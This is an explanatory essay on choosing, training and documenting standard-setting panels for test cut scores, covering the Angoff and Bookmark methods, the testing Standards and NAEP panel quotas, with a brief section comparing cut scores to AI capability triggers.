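# Procedural evidence for cut scores: choosing, training and documenting the panel

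## What procedural evidence is and why cut scores depend on it

A cut score is the point on a test's score scale at which a decision about the test taker changes. On the bar examination, a law graduate who scores at or above it passes, and one who scores a point lower fails. School systems use cut scores to sort pupils into levels such as Basic, Proficient and Advanced, licensing boards use them to decide who may practise a profession, and employers use them to screen applicants. Most cut scores start with a panel of people who know the subject or the job and give judgments about the test. An analyst then turns the judgments into a number. Specialists call this process standard setting. Procedural evidence is the record showing that the organisers chose the panel well, trained and instructed it properly, followed their plan and wrote down what they did.

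A small change in a cut score can affect many people. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist whose framework most later writers on the subject use, gives a medical example in The Bar Examiner (2002), a journal about admission to the legal profession. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25, which reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. For someone five feet six inches tall, the threshold fell from about 170 pounds to about 155.

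Once the distribution of scores is known, the cut score determines the pass rate, and moving it changes the pass rate most where scores bunch together. If two groups of candidates have different score distributions, raising the cut score by a few points can cause many more people to fail in one group and hardly any more in the other, which is one reason cut scores are challenged in court.

### The level and the number

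The rest of the subject depends on a distinction Kane drew in a 1994 paper between the performance standard and the passing score, his term for a cut score on a pass/fail test. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) quotes his definitions. The performance standard is "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose", and the passing score is a point on the score scale. Someone has to describe the performance standard in words, and the cut score is the number used in its place to make decisions.

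Nearly everyone will agree, for example, that a lifeguard must be able to swim out some distance and swim back with an unconscious person. That is a performance standard. They can still disagree about how far, how fast, and how heavy the person should be, and a swimming test needs a figure for each.

The performance standard may be vague or unreasonable, or the cut score may be a poor translation of a good standard. Kane thinks vagueness in the performance standard does more damage, because it leaves the cut score with no definite level of competence to approximate. A licensing board that knows what level it wants can tolerate some imprecision in the cut score.

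The performance level description, the written account of what someone at a given level knows and can do, therefore matters a great deal. Cizek and colleagues point out that it can be too thin or too detailed. A thin description gives panelists little to work with. A very detailed one causes problems when classification depends on the total score, because many test takers will reach the level without some listed skill, or miss the level despite having it.

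The panel seldom makes the final decision on cut scores. As Cizek and colleagues explain, it recommends them to a policy body, such as a state board of education or a licensing agency, which can adopt, adjust or reject the recommendation.

### The Angoff calculation

The Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, is one of the most widely used ways of turning judgments into a cut score. Panelists first imagine a borderline test taker, whom *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination* (Pitoniak, 2002) describes as having "just enough" knowledge, skill or ability to meet the performance standard. Then, for each item on the test, they estimate the chance that this person would answer correctly.

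Here is an invented case with three panelists and a four-item test:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Panelist B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Panelist C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Each row adds up to the number of items that the panelist expects the borderline test taker to get right. The recommended cut score is the mean of the three sums:

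$$\text{cut score} = \frac{2.6 + 2.2 + 3.0}{3} = 2.6 \text{ out of } 4$$

Averaging the ratings for each item and then adding the four averages gives the same answer. Since nobody can score 2.6 on a test of four right-or-wrong items, a candidate needs 3 to pass.

The cut score is a simple calculation from the panelists' ratings, so it depends on who is on the panel. Without Panelist C, it would have been 2.4, and without Panelist B, 2.8. On a hundred-item test with the same pattern of ratings, those two panels would recommend cut scores of 60 and 70, so a candidate who scored 65 would pass under the first panel and fail under the second.

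Real panels differ too. Pitoniak describes a certification study from 2000 in which two panels used the Angoff method and set passing scores three points apart. The same panels also used a method in which panelists discuss the passing score directly and try to agree on it. Their scores were then within a point of each other, although one panel never reached agreement and used an average instead.

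### Why nobody can check the answer

If one panel recommends a cut score of 60 and another recommends 70, no better measurement can show which is right. Ronald Hambleton, whom Pitoniak quotes, wrote in 1998 that "there are no true performance standards waiting to be discovered". Cizek and colleagues treat this as settled doctrine in measurement theory. On their account, panelists don't find an existing boundary between "competent" and "not competent". They create these categories by translating a policy decision, usually in the form of a performance level description, into a location on the score scale.

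Competence comes in degrees, so a candidate one point above the cut score is practically indistinguishable from one a point below it, wherever the cut score is set. Lorrie Shepard made this point in 1980, and it holds even for an excellent test.

Two years earlier, Gene Glass had argued that all such standards are arbitrary, and that building large testing schemes on an unsolved problem was wishful thinking. His critics, including Shepard and Hambleton, agreed that standards are arbitrary in the sense that they rest on judgment, but denied that they have to be capricious.

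Kane takes a position between the two camps because the facts constrain some standards much more than others. Some standards are tied to a definite risk. A building in an earthquake zone has to be strong enough for the stresses that earthquakes in the area typically produce. If a job regularly involves lifting fifty pounds, a fifty-pound lifting test isn't arbitrary. There is still some latitude, such as how much safety margin the building should have, but the facts confine the choice to a fairly narrow range. A high school graduation test in mathematics is at the other extreme. Future physicists need calculus and many other people get by on arithmetic, so no fact determines how much mathematics a graduate must know. Most professional licensing is in between, because there is a real risk to the public but the job is too varied for anyone to derive a pass mark directly from it.

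When the facts don't settle exactly where a cut score should fall, a board can show a candidate who failed by a point that qualified people set the score in a sensible way, with a clear account of what they were supposed to judge, though this doesn't show that the score is correct. Drawing on the legal theory of due process, Gregory Cizek built this idea into his 1993 definition of standard setting as the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules that ends in a number. A jury's verdict similarly gets much of its authority from how the court selected and instructed the jurors. Procedure is only part of the justification for a cut score, however, and whether it could ever be enough on its own is disputed.

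Process also deserves scrutiny because it can influence the cut score. Cizek and colleagues describe the opening briefing as a pivotal point in the meeting. If a state wants to "ratchet up" expectations, a person of high status might open by telling panelists how undemanding the old examination was and how employers' needs have grown. Such a briefing encourages the panel to set a high cut score before anyone has looked at an item. Reviewers can check for this in the script of the briefing, but not from the cut score alone.

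### Kane's three kinds of evidence

Kane, following the psychologist Lee Cronbach, treats validation as a search for what might be wrong with an interpretation. His framework for cut scores lists three places to look for such problems.

Procedural evidence concerns how the study was designed and run, including who sat on the panel, what training they had, and whether the organisers did what they had planned. Internal evidence concerns whether the judgments are consistent with one another and whether a similar panel would reproduce the result. In the four-item example, the three sums have a standard deviation of 0.4. Dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of about 0.23 points for the panel's mean, or nearly 6 points on the hundred-item version. This treats the panelists as an independent random sample of the people who might have served, which is a generous assumption.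 External evidence comes from outside the study. For instance, another standard-setting method may give a similar cut score, or people who pass may do better on an independent measure.

The three can conflict, as they did in Pitoniak's own study. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants recruited two panels of eight accountants for the study. Each panel used two methods to set cut scores for one section of the examination that American accountants take to qualify. In the Direct Consensus method, panelists said how many items in each small cluster a borderline candidate would get right, and then debated the total. In the Item Cluster method, they looked at actual candidates' answers and rated each set on a six-point scale from "hopeless" to "exceptional".

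The internal evidence favoured the Item Cluster method, which gave consistent cut scores across the two panels, while Direct Consensus did not. The external evidence favoured Direct Consensus, because its cut scores were higher and implied pass rates closer to the examination's usual ones. Panelists also generally felt more positive about Direct Consensus, which counts as procedural evidence in its favour.

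The inconsistency in the Direct Consensus scores supports only limited conclusions. The two runs of each method differed in panel, test form and time of day, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. But the Item Cluster scores stayed consistent despite the same changes. A board choosing between these methods would have to decide which kind of evidence mattered more to it, and Kane's framework has no formula for weighing them.

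### The five procedural criteria

The claim that a process was sound is too vague to audit. In her 2003 doctoral dissertation, Pitoniak broke it into five criteria: explicitness, practicability, implementation, panelist feedback and documentation. Hambleton and Pitoniak included them in their 2006 chapter on standard setting in *Educational Measurement*, the field's standard reference work.

Explicitness means that the organisers state the study's purpose and steps clearly in advance. Otherwise, they could wait until they had seen the ratings and then pick the rule for combining them that gives the cut score they want.

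A method is practicable if staff can carry it out and analyse the data without great difficulty, and if people outside the field can follow it and find it credible. The Angoff method is less practicable than its simple arithmetic suggests. Pitoniak remarks in the earlier thesis that panelists who understand the calculation often still cannot see how averaging and adding item ratings could lead to a sensible pass mark.

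Implementation covers how systematically and rigorously the organisers selected and trained the panelists, defined the performance standard and collected the ratings. For example, Pitoniak's plan called for accountants with three to seven years in practice who were supervising newly qualified colleagues. The panelists who came had between 3 and 22 years of experience, and each panel included one person who had supervised no new accountants in the previous two years. Neither departure ruins the study, and readers can weigh both because Pitoniak reported them.

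Panelist feedback is the extent to which panelists have confidence in the process and in the cut score it produced. Organisers usually collect it with a questionnaire. It is easy to overrate, as a 1995 study by Hambleton and Barbara Plake shows. They worked with an American board that certifies experienced teachers, using an extension of the Angoff method in which a strong performance on one exercise can make up for a weak one on another. The panelists reported high confidence in the result, but their questionnaires also showed that they thought candidates should have to pass certain exercises outright, which that method doesn't allow. This discrepancy between the panelists' confidence and their views made Hambleton and Plake doubt the standard.

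Documentation is the extent to which the organisers review and record the features of the study so that others can evaluate it and the policy body can explain it. The other four criteria depend on documentation in practice, because if nobody recorded the training, an auditor two years later will find it hard to tell whether it was excellent or never took place.

### What the testing Standards require

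Professional bodies have turned much of this into formal expectations. In the United States, the main text is the *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014), which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) wrote jointly with two larger bodies, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Four of its standards directly concern panels and cut scores. Standard 1.9 is in the chapter on validity, and Standards 5.21 to 5.23 are in the chapter on scores, scales and cut scores.

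Standard 1.9 applies whenever a validity argument rests partly on the opinions of expert judges. The test developer should then fully describe how it selected the experts and obtained their judgments, and should present their qualifications and experience. The description should cover any training and instructions, whether the experts decided independently, and how closely they agreed. If the experts talked to one another or exchanged information, the developer should explain how they could have influenced one another.

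Under Standard 5.21, anyone who proposes a score interpretation that involves a cut score should clearly document the rationale for the cut score and the procedures used to set it. Standard 5.22 applies when cut scores are based on direct judgments of item or test performance, as in the Angoff method. The organisers should design the task so that panelists can apply their knowledge and experience in a reasonable way. Under Standard 5.23, sound data on how test performance relates to relevant criteria should inform the cut score where feasible.

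In Kane's terms, three of the four expectations are mainly about procedure, though the requirement to report agreement calls for a little internal evidence. The one that calls for external evidence allows exceptions. That seems about right given how rarely good external criteria exist, but it means a testing programme can satisfy most of the expectations by keeping good records.

Anyone checking a study against these standards should note that their numbers differ between the 1999 and 2014 editions. Cizek and colleagues wrote their module, still a useful introduction, before the 2014 edition, so they quote the 1999 text. Standard 1.9 in the 2014 edition corresponds to 1.7 in the 1999 edition, and 5.21, 5.22 and 5.23 correspond to 4.19, 4.21 and 4.20, respectively. Both editions are free to download from AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*.

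The 2014 edition of the Standards is being revised. AERA, APA and NCME named the revision committee in June 2024, in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). By spring 2026 the committee was presenting its work to members, and NCME's conference programme (2026) lists a joint session on the opening "Foundations" chapters for 10 April. NCME's June *President's Message* (2026) put the revision "on track for public comment in early fall". The August *President's Message* (2026) mentions plans for a webinar on the revised Standards but gives no date for comment or publication. APA's comment portal (2026) has listed calls closing on 5 October and 6 November, neither about the Standards, though another sponsor could host the consultation. The 2014 edition is still the one to work from for a study under way in October 2026.

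### The same problem with an AI model as the test taker

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. An AI capability trigger is a result on these evaluations at which a developer or regulator must act, for example by adding safeguards or halting deployment. It is a cut score where the test taker is a model. The performance standard would describe a dangerous level of capability, and the trigger would be the score used to represent that level.

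Setting a trigger raises the same question as setting a pass mark because capability, like competence, comes in degrees. A model just under the line will be much like one just over it, and no experiment will show the score at which "dangerous" begins. Kane's earthquake example offers some hope, since a trigger is at least tied to a specific risk, unlike a graduation test. But engineers know what earthquakes do to buildings because there have been many earthquakes. When a harm has never happened, there is no such record to narrow the range of scores, and more of the choice depends on judgment.

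AI testing is already adopting some of this discipline. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on automated benchmark tests of language models. One of its central recommendations is that evaluators first document what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results, which is called explicitness in standard setting. Somebody also has to choose the number for a trigger, and an outsider who doubts that choice is in much the same position as the candidate who failed by a point. Neither can check the number against a true value, so the place to start is the record of who chose it and how.

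## Planning the study and justifying the method

An outsider can check whether the organisers followed their plan, including the rule for combining the ratings, only if the organisers wrote it down before the panel met.

Suppose five panelists' ratings give cut scores of 58, 60, 61, 62 and 79 on a hundred-item test. The mean is 64, the median is 61, and the mean without the panelist at 79 is about 60. Each of these can be defended, but anyone who picks the rule after seeing the ratings is in effect picking the cut score. Hambleton (1999), in *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process*, says the median may be preferable when the panel is small or the ratings are lopsided. Zieky and Perie, in the ETS guide *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, include the exclusion of judgments among the questions that a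 study's managers should consider.

The table lists what the organisers should decide in advance, with entries for an invented study. In that study, a state uses a test of a hundred multiple-choice items to license water-treatment operators.

| What to fix | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an applicant may run a treatment plant unsupervised |
| Policy body | The state licensing board, which may change the recommendation but must publish its reasons |
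| Performance level description | A separate committee of operators and trainers writes one page on the borderline operator, and the board approves it before the panel meets |
| Method | Angoff, with a written rationale |
| Rounds | Two, with discussion in between, then one chance to revise |
| Combining rule | The median of the panelists' final cut scores, with no exclusions |
| Data shown | Item difficulties after round one, pass rates after round two |
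| Failed study | Two half-panels, working separately, end up more than 6 points apart |

The last row needs the most thought. Hambleton recommends splitting a panel at random into smaller groups that work independently, because a large difference between them casts doubt on the result. If one half arrives at 62 and the other at 68, the average is 65, and its estimated standard error is half the gap:

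$$SE = \frac{|68 - 62|}{2} = 3 \text{ points}$$

An estimate from two values is very rough. It is also hard to judge in the abstract whether 3 points is too many, so the board should look at how many candidates are affected. If 90 out of 1,000 usually score between 62 and 67, those 90 would pass under one half-panel's cut score and fail under the other's. The board can decide beforehand whether it could defend that.

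The plan also has to be feasible with the people and time available. Zieky and Perie give the example of reading and mathematics tests in six school grades. Twelve panels of about 13 people, each meeting for two days, require 312 panelist-days and 96 staff-days, plus more staff time to document the meetings.

### Hambleton's eleven steps

Hambleton puts the work in this order:

1. Choose a panel that is large and represents the people with a stake in the decision.
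2. Choose a method, prepare the training materials and settle the agenda.
3. Write the performance level descriptions.
4. Train the panelists, and have them practise giving ratings.
5. Collect the first ratings and summarise them.
6. Hold a discussion of the ratings, alongside data on how test takers actually performed.
7. Collect a second set of ratings, with further rounds if the plan calls for them.
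8. Calculate the cut scores.
9. Show the panelists impact data, such as the pass rate their cut scores would produce.
10. Let them revise, settle the recommendation and survey their confidence in it.
11. Compile the validity evidence and the technical documentation.

Steps 1 to 3 mostly belong to the planning stage, as do several decisions about the later steps, such as how many rounds of ratings to hold. Two rounds are typical, but panels for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the American national survey of what school pupils know, have used as many as five.

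Step 9, showing panelists the impact data, is the most disputed. Many policymakers think panelists should set cut scores without knowing the consequences, which are for the policy body to weigh. Panelists who see pass rates early may rely on them before forming their own view. Those who see them at the end of a two- or three-day meeting often refuse to change their cut scores, because doing so would feel like "playing with the numbers". Cizek and colleagues give a ten-step version of Hambleton's list, adapted from a 1998 paper of his, that has no separate step for impact data. Organisers can defend either showing or withholding the data, provided they decide before they know the pass rate.

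The list suits methods in which panelists judge items or samples of work better than methods in which they judge the test takers themselves. Hambleton last revised the paper in December 2000, so anyone planning a study today would also benefit from reading the chapter by Ferrara, Davis-Becker, Kannan and Reynolds in NCME's *Educational Measurement, Fifth Edition*, which presents a cognitive and social model of standard setting and is free to download.

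### The purpose and the opening briefing

Zieky and Perie start earlier than Hambleton does, with the reasons for wanting a cut score. They ask policymakers to describe which decisions it will be used for, how people make those decisions now and exactly how the cut score would produce each expected benefit. Some of those benefits turn out not to follow from a cut score. For example, if the aim is better teaching, a cut score can help identify struggling schools, but classifying a child as below Proficient doesn't teach the child anything.

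The exercise can also show that one cut score isn't enough. A university that tests the English of foreign applicants may need more fluency from students of English literature than from students of mathematics, and a single compromise score may suit neither department.

The purpose stated in the opening briefing can affect where panelists set the cut score. In 1994 the measurement specialist Robert Linn distinguished four purposes: exhortation, exemplification, accountability for educators and certification of student achievement. The "ratchet up" briefing described earlier is exhortation, and it encourages a high cut score. A briefing meant for exemplification would focus on concrete examples of the skills in the curriculum, which puts less pressure on the panelists' choice of score. Accountability could plausibly push the score in either direction, since officials may want a high one, while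 teachers whose schools will be judged by the pass rate have a reason to want a low one.

Failing a test has more serious consequences when the test is used for certification. Hambleton compares using a test to identify pupils who need help with using it to award high school diplomas. He expects panelists to set a fairly high cut score in the first case, so that more pupils get help, and a very different one for the diploma. He cites no experiment, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because panelists who know what happens to people below the cut score will take it into account.

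The organisers should still explain the purpose. Panelists in the water-treatment study need to know that a pass lets someone run a plant alone, but they don't need a speech about how easy the last examination was. As a safeguard, the organisers can write the briefing out in full and have someone independent read it beforehand.

Comparing half-panels won't reveal a slanted briefing if both halves heard it. Organisers often brief and train everyone together to save money, then split the panel afterwards. The two halves may therefore agree closely on a cut score that the briefing pushed up.

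### Performance level descriptions

In Zieky and Perie's account, policymakers choose the number of levels, their labels and a general definition of each. People who know the subject and the test takers then write the detailed descriptions, and the policymakers approve them before anyone uses them. Three levels in six grades and two subjects require 36 descriptions, and the writers have to coordinate so that Basic in fourth-grade reading doesn't demand more than Proficient in the fifth grade. Zieky and Perie advise against more than three or four levels because larger numbers are difficult to tell apart.

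Sources differ on whether the panel may write the descriptions itself. Hambleton allows it, and Zieky and Perie accept it if the schedule leaves enough time for both tasks. Cizek and colleagues strongly prefer a separate committee, with the panel at most elaborating on the approved text before it starts rating. A separate committee seems the better default, because if the panel decides both what Proficient means and what score represents it, the policy body has no chance to settle what the level means before a score is proposed.

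A usable description of a performance level lets a panelist judge whether someone at that level could answer a given item. The NAEP descriptions for fourth-grade reading nearly do this. Basic readers understand the overall meaning of a text, while Proficient readers can also draw inferences from it, so a panelist can ask whether a question requires an inference. Pennsylvania's descriptions for eighth-grade mathematics are harder to apply. Apprentice students have a "partial understanding" of basic concepts and Proficient students a "general understanding", and it isn't obvious which of these is enough to solve a particular fractions problem. Hambleton reprints both sets to illustrate the detail panelists need, though only the NAEP set seems to include it.

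The writers must also make clear whether they are describing everyone in a category or only the people at its lower edge. If panelists mistake a description of the typical Proficient student for a description of the borderline student, the cut score will be too high for the level the policy body approved.

How the writers work may also matter. Some base their descriptions on the content of the specific test, while others keep them generic. Mills and Jaeger found some evidence in 1998 that test-based descriptions lead to lower cut scores, but Hambleton thought the result needed replicating. In the Bookmark method, as its developers practised it around 2000, panelists completed the descriptions only after setting the cut scores, because the developers reasoned that panelists understood the test best by then. Hambleton treats the effect of this order as an open question. It does weaken the procedural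 evidence, because panelists can't have used a description that didn't exist when they made their ratings.

### What a rationale has to show

A rationale may first have to explain why the organisers are using a panel at all. Colleges have often used a statistical model to place new students in ordinary or remedial courses. The model uses earlier students' grades to predict how likely someone with a given score is to pass the course. Morgan (2010) argues in *Best Practices for Setting Placement Cut Scores in Postsecondary Education* that this method still requires judgment, because grades mean different things in different classrooms and someone has to decide what chance of passing is good enough. She favours using a panel to set the first cut score, then using the statistics to check how well it works.

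The choice of method should rest on four grounds: whether it suits the format of the test, whether the panelists know enough to use it, whether it produces the kind of decision the policy body needs, and what research has found about it. Hambleton also mentions the time available and the organisers' experience with the method. Those can decide between methods that are otherwise equally suitable, but they won't convince a candidate who failed that the choice was justified.

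The Angoff method suits multiple-choice tests and works well for a single pass/fail decision. It is demanding because panelists must know the borderline test taker well enough to estimate the probability that he or she will answer each item correctly. People who supervise beginners may be able to do that, but a distinguished specialist who hasn't met a beginner in years may not. The research record is long but contested, and Hambleton reports that some researchers would avoid the method because they doubt its validity.

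In the **Bookmark** method, panelists get a booklet with one item per page, ordered from easiest to hardest. Each panelist puts a marker at the first item on which a borderline test taker's chance of success drops below a stated figure, usually 67%. The method can also handle questions with written answers, because each of these appears in the booklet once for every score point, with a sample answer. It can also produce several cut scores on one test, which school systems usually need.

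The cut score isn't the page number. It is the level of ability at which a test taker would have a 67% chance on the marked item. In the Rasch model, a common statistical model of test performance, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the person's ability θ and the item's difficulty δ:

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

Setting P to 0.67 and solving gives

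$$\theta = \delta + \ln\frac{0.67}{0.33} \approx \delta + 0.708$$

With a 50% criterion, θ would equal δ. If the panelists left their markers where they were, switching from 67% to 50% would lower the cut score by 0.708 units on the ability scale. In theory, they would compensate by moving the markers further into the booklet. Whether they can do this in practice is less clear, and Cizek and colleagues list panelists' use of these percentages as a topic for future research. The statistical arguments also differ. Huynh supported 67% for one model in 2000, while Wang preferred 50% for the Rasch model in 2003. The plan therefore has to state the percentage as well as the name of the method.

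With Bookmark, panelists don't have to put a number on every item, but they still have to imagine a borderline test taker and think about probabilities. *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise* describes a related method in which panelists match items to the level descriptions instead, which is closer to what subject experts already know how to do. Bookmark also requires difficulty data from real test takers before the panel meets. Eighteen American states were using some version of Bookmark by 2000, four years after its introduction, but this shows that the method was popular more than that it was valid.

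Panelists can sort complete booklets or essays into levels, or they can classify test takers and let the analyst find the score that best separates the groups. Sorting work suits writing and practical tasks, and it draws on something teachers do all the time. It works poorly for a mostly multiple-choice test, because panelists end up counting correct answers instead of judging quality. Classifying test takers works only if the panelists know them well. Either approach can be used for a decision with several levels if the level descriptions are clear enough to sort by. In 2000 Hambleton considered the methods for written and practical tasks less developed than those for multiple-choice tests, and thought none of them had been fully validated, so a rationale for using one should cite more recent research.

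Here is a poor rationale for the water-treatment study:

> We chose the Angoff method because it is the most widely used method in licensing. Our contractor has applied it successfully in more than forty studies.

Nothing in it is about this test, these panelists or this decision, and the same two sentences could go into the report of any study. A better one might read:

All hundred items are multiple-choice, and the board needs a single pass/fail point. Every panelist supervises newly licensed operators and sees which tasks they get wrong, so panelists can draw on that experience to judge how likely a borderline operator is to answer an item correctly. Some researchers doubt that panelists can estimate these probabilities well, so we will compare the first-round ratings with actual item difficulties and report the result even if the match is poor.

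### Review, pilot and changes to the plan

The organisers should send the plan to an independent technical committee before the meeting, because flaws in the study are hard to fix once the panelists have gone home. The committee is a small group of measurement specialists who don't work for the organisers or their contractor and have nothing to gain from a high or low cut score. Many American state testing programmes have a standing committee that can review the plan. The members need to see the rationale, the level descriptions, the briefing and the rating forms. They should comment in writing, and the organisers should answer each comment and date the final version. Hambleton's twenty questions for judging a finished study would make a good agenda, and he suggests asking them at the planning stage too.

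A pilot reveals problems that reviewers can't see on paper. The first attempt to set cut scores for NAEP ran short of time because the organisers had misjudged how long the steps would take, and they had to recall 60 panelists from around the country for a second meeting. Hambleton and Barbara Plake ran three field tests of two new methods and found something worth changing in each test. In one application of a booklet-sorting method, the panelists struggled to read photocopies of pupils' work and didn't have enough desk space to sort it.

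A change to the plan isn't a fault in itself. It is an approved adaptation if the organisers record it with a reason and clear it with the reviewers before any ratings exist. For instance, they might drop the practice ratings because the same panel rated a similar test a few months earlier. If a facilitator drops them because the morning ran late and nobody records it, that is an undocumented deviation. The two panels may have done the same thing, but readers of the second report will wrongly believe that the panelists practised.

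When something goes wrong on the day, the organisers should record what they changed, when, who agreed to it and whether any of them had already seen the ratings. Pitoniak did the essential part of this by reporting that some of her accountants fell outside the planned range of experience. Whether anyone had seen the ratings matters most when the change affects the calculation, as leaving out the panelist at 79 would.

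## Choosing the panel

People with different jobs can recommend different cut scores even when they follow the same written plan. The organisers of the water-treatment study have to decide which groups to invite, how many people to invite from each, and whether anyone on the panel should represent the people who drink the water.

### What a panel should represent

Organisers usually promise a "representative" panel, which can mean either that the panel resembles a sample of the people qualified to judge or that everyone affected has a voice. The word has the first meaning in the 1999 testing Standards, which Cizek and colleagues quote. Under those Standards, a panel should be large and representative enough that "results would not vary greatly if the process were replicated".

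Most programmes want panel members who know the test takers and who know the content well enough to see what an item requires. They also want the people affected by the decision to have some say in it.

Knowledge of the content and knowledge of the candidates often don't go together, since a distinguished specialist may no longer meet any beginners. In *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*, Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018) want every panelist to have both. They recommend including at least a few recently certified people, who they say often have more realistic expectations of a borderline candidate. They cite no study for this, though it is plausible. Jerry Reid, who co-wrote the overview, also wrote a chapter with Mark Raymond on selecting and training panelists (2001). Morgan recommends it for its extensive treatment of the subject.

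Giving the public a voice can conflict with requiring both kinds of knowledge. A resident who drinks the water has a stake in who runs the plant, but probably can't estimate how many borderline operators would correctly answer a question about chlorine dosing. For college placement tests, Morgan would usually limit outsiders such as local employers to one or two seats and still require them to know the subject. NAEP, by contrast, gave the general public almost a third of the seats.

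The purposes of the tests explain some of this difference. NAEP's levels describe what the nation wants its pupils to know, and parents and employers are as entitled as teachers to an opinion on that. The standard for a licensing test is based on what safe practice requires. For a licence, it seems better to reserve the panel for people who can do the rating task, and to let the public influence the performance level description and the policy body's final decision.

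### NAEP's quotas

*Setting Achievement Levels* (2017), part of an evaluation by the National Academies, describes how NAEP's governing board chose its panels for reading and mathematics in 1992. The board planned one panel of 20 people for each subject in grades 4, 8 and 12. Each panel would have 11 teachers (55%), 3 other educators (15%) and 6 members of the general public (30%), plus two people in reserve.

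No national list of eligible people existed, so the board and its contractor, ACT, couldn't draw a random sample of panelists. They drew a random sample of school districts instead, stratified by region, enrolment, type of school and the socioeconomic status of the community. They then looked for people in and around these districts who could nominate panelists. This gave them 424 nominators for mathematics and 353 for reading, each of whom could name up to four people per grade.

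Teachers needed five years' experience, including two in the subject at that grade, and someone in a position to judge had to consider them "outstanding". Members of the public had to be familiar with the subject at that grade and couldn't be current or former educators.

The districts were chosen at random, but the panelists were not. People who nominated members of the public or non-teaching educators could nominate themselves, and subject organisations could lobby nominators to choose particular people. This favoured people who were keen to take part. Teachers also had to be outstanding, so the panels did not represent ordinary teachers, who may expect something different of a borderline pupil.

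The National Academies also report who was nominated and who served:

| | Quota | Maths nominees | Maths panelists | Reading nominees | Reading panelists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 55% | 23.6% | 52.9% | 36.1% | 56.5% |
| Other educators | 15% | 42.6% | 19.1% | 37.7% | 16.1% |
| General public | 30% | 34.0% | 27.9% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Women | none | 55.9% | 58.8% | 80.0% | 75.8% |

The mix of roles on the panels came within about four percentage points of the quotas, even though teachers made up less than a quarter of the maths nominees. The board had also asked for a balance of men and women, but the reading pool was 80% women, so the selectors had little room to achieve it. About 40% of the reading panelists were nominated by people in the Southeast, one of four regions. Panelists rated the reading panels 4.2 out of 5 on average for being representative, compared with 4.5 for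 the maths panels.

Publishing the figures was good practice because it lets readers compare 52.9% with 55%. *Mathematics Achievement Levels*, an official account of the same exercise, describes the maths panels as proportionally representative of the nation by region, race and gender "to the extent possible", a phrase readers cannot check. The National Academies concluded that the selection process had probably produced a wide range of views, although critics disputed the levels on other grounds.

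The National Assessment Governing Board later loosened the quotas. Its committee papers from March 2018 called for a review of the composition, qualifications and size of panels, including how to define a "general public" panelist. The policy the board adopted that November, *Developing Student Achievement Levels for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2018), requires a majority of panelists to be teachers. There may be at most half as many other educators as teachers, and the remaining panelists must be non-educators, such as parents, researchers and employers.

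These rules allow very different panels, so a study under this policy still needs its own numerical targets. For example, a panel of 24 could have 16 teachers, 7 other educators and 1 non-educator, or 13 teachers, 1 other educator and 10 non-educators. The policy also requires each panelist to have expertise in the subject and experience in educating pupils at that grade, which few parents or employers will have unless they have worked in education.

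### Setting targets and filling them

Credentialing bodies have gone further than most in asking for numbers on the make-up of panels. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits certification programmes in the United States. Its guidance, the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Quantifying Panel Targets* (2024), explains that a programme can't meet the NCCA's standard on panels just by stating that its panel will be representative. The programme has to define the characteristics that matter, document how common each is among the people it certifies, and set targets for the particular panel. These targets can be ranges, minimums or maximums, such as a cap on the number of panelists who have held the certificate for over ten years. The programme should also set a minimum panel size.

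For the water-treatment study, the organisers would first define who is eligible, for example licensed operators who supervise new ones. They can check eligibility with the state's licence register and a short questionnaire to employers. Some fields have no such register, which will also be a problem when choosing experts for a panel on AI.

Next, they set targets for a panel of 20 and, on the day, record who came:

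| Characteristic | Share of licensed operators | Target | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at an urban plant | 35% | 6 to 8 | 12 |
| Works at a rural or small-town plant | 65% | 12 to 14 | 8 |
| Licensed less than five years ago | 25% | At least 4 | 4 |
| Supervises new operators | Not recorded | All 20 | 20 |
| From any one employer | Varies | At most 2 | 2 |

The panel met every target except the first two, and the record of invitations shows why it missed those. The organisers invited 40 people, 14 from urban plants and 26 from rural ones, the same split as in the profession. Twelve of the 14 urban operators accepted, but only 8 of the 26 rural ones did. A small plant may have nobody to cover for an operator who is away for two days.

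Without a record of refusals, a reader would see only that the panel was too urban, and might suspect the organisers of favouring urban operators. The record also helps the organisers fix the problem next time. If 31% of rural operators accept, the organisers need to invite about 42 to get 13. They could also pay for cover at small plants, or keep a reserve list for each target so that a rural operator who declines is replaced by another rural operator.

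It helps to ask people why they declined, because some reasons may be closely related to their views on the cut score. A clash of dates probably has little to do with those views. But if operators refuse to take part because they think the examination is pointless, the panel will lack their views even if it meets every target in the table.

The organisers should compare attendance with the targets before anyone rates an item, while they can still postpone, call in reserves or continue and record the shortfall. The NCCA guidance mentions a template for showing how a programme met its targets, and warns that completing the template does not replace having set the targets.

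This information easily goes missing. NAEP's 1992 record, for example, has no community type for about 15% of the people who nominated maths panelists and 8% of those who nominated reading panelists. Asking for each characteristic on the acceptance form would have been easier than reconstructing it later.

### Interests in the result

The people who know a profession best usually have some interest in who enters it. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe opposing incentives. Training programmes have reason to want more candidates to pass, because they need tuition income and their accreditation may depend partly on their students' examination results. Established practitioners may benefit from fewer competitors. Medieval guilds controlled entry to their trades, which would have affected wages and prices, and critics say licensing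 has similar effects today.

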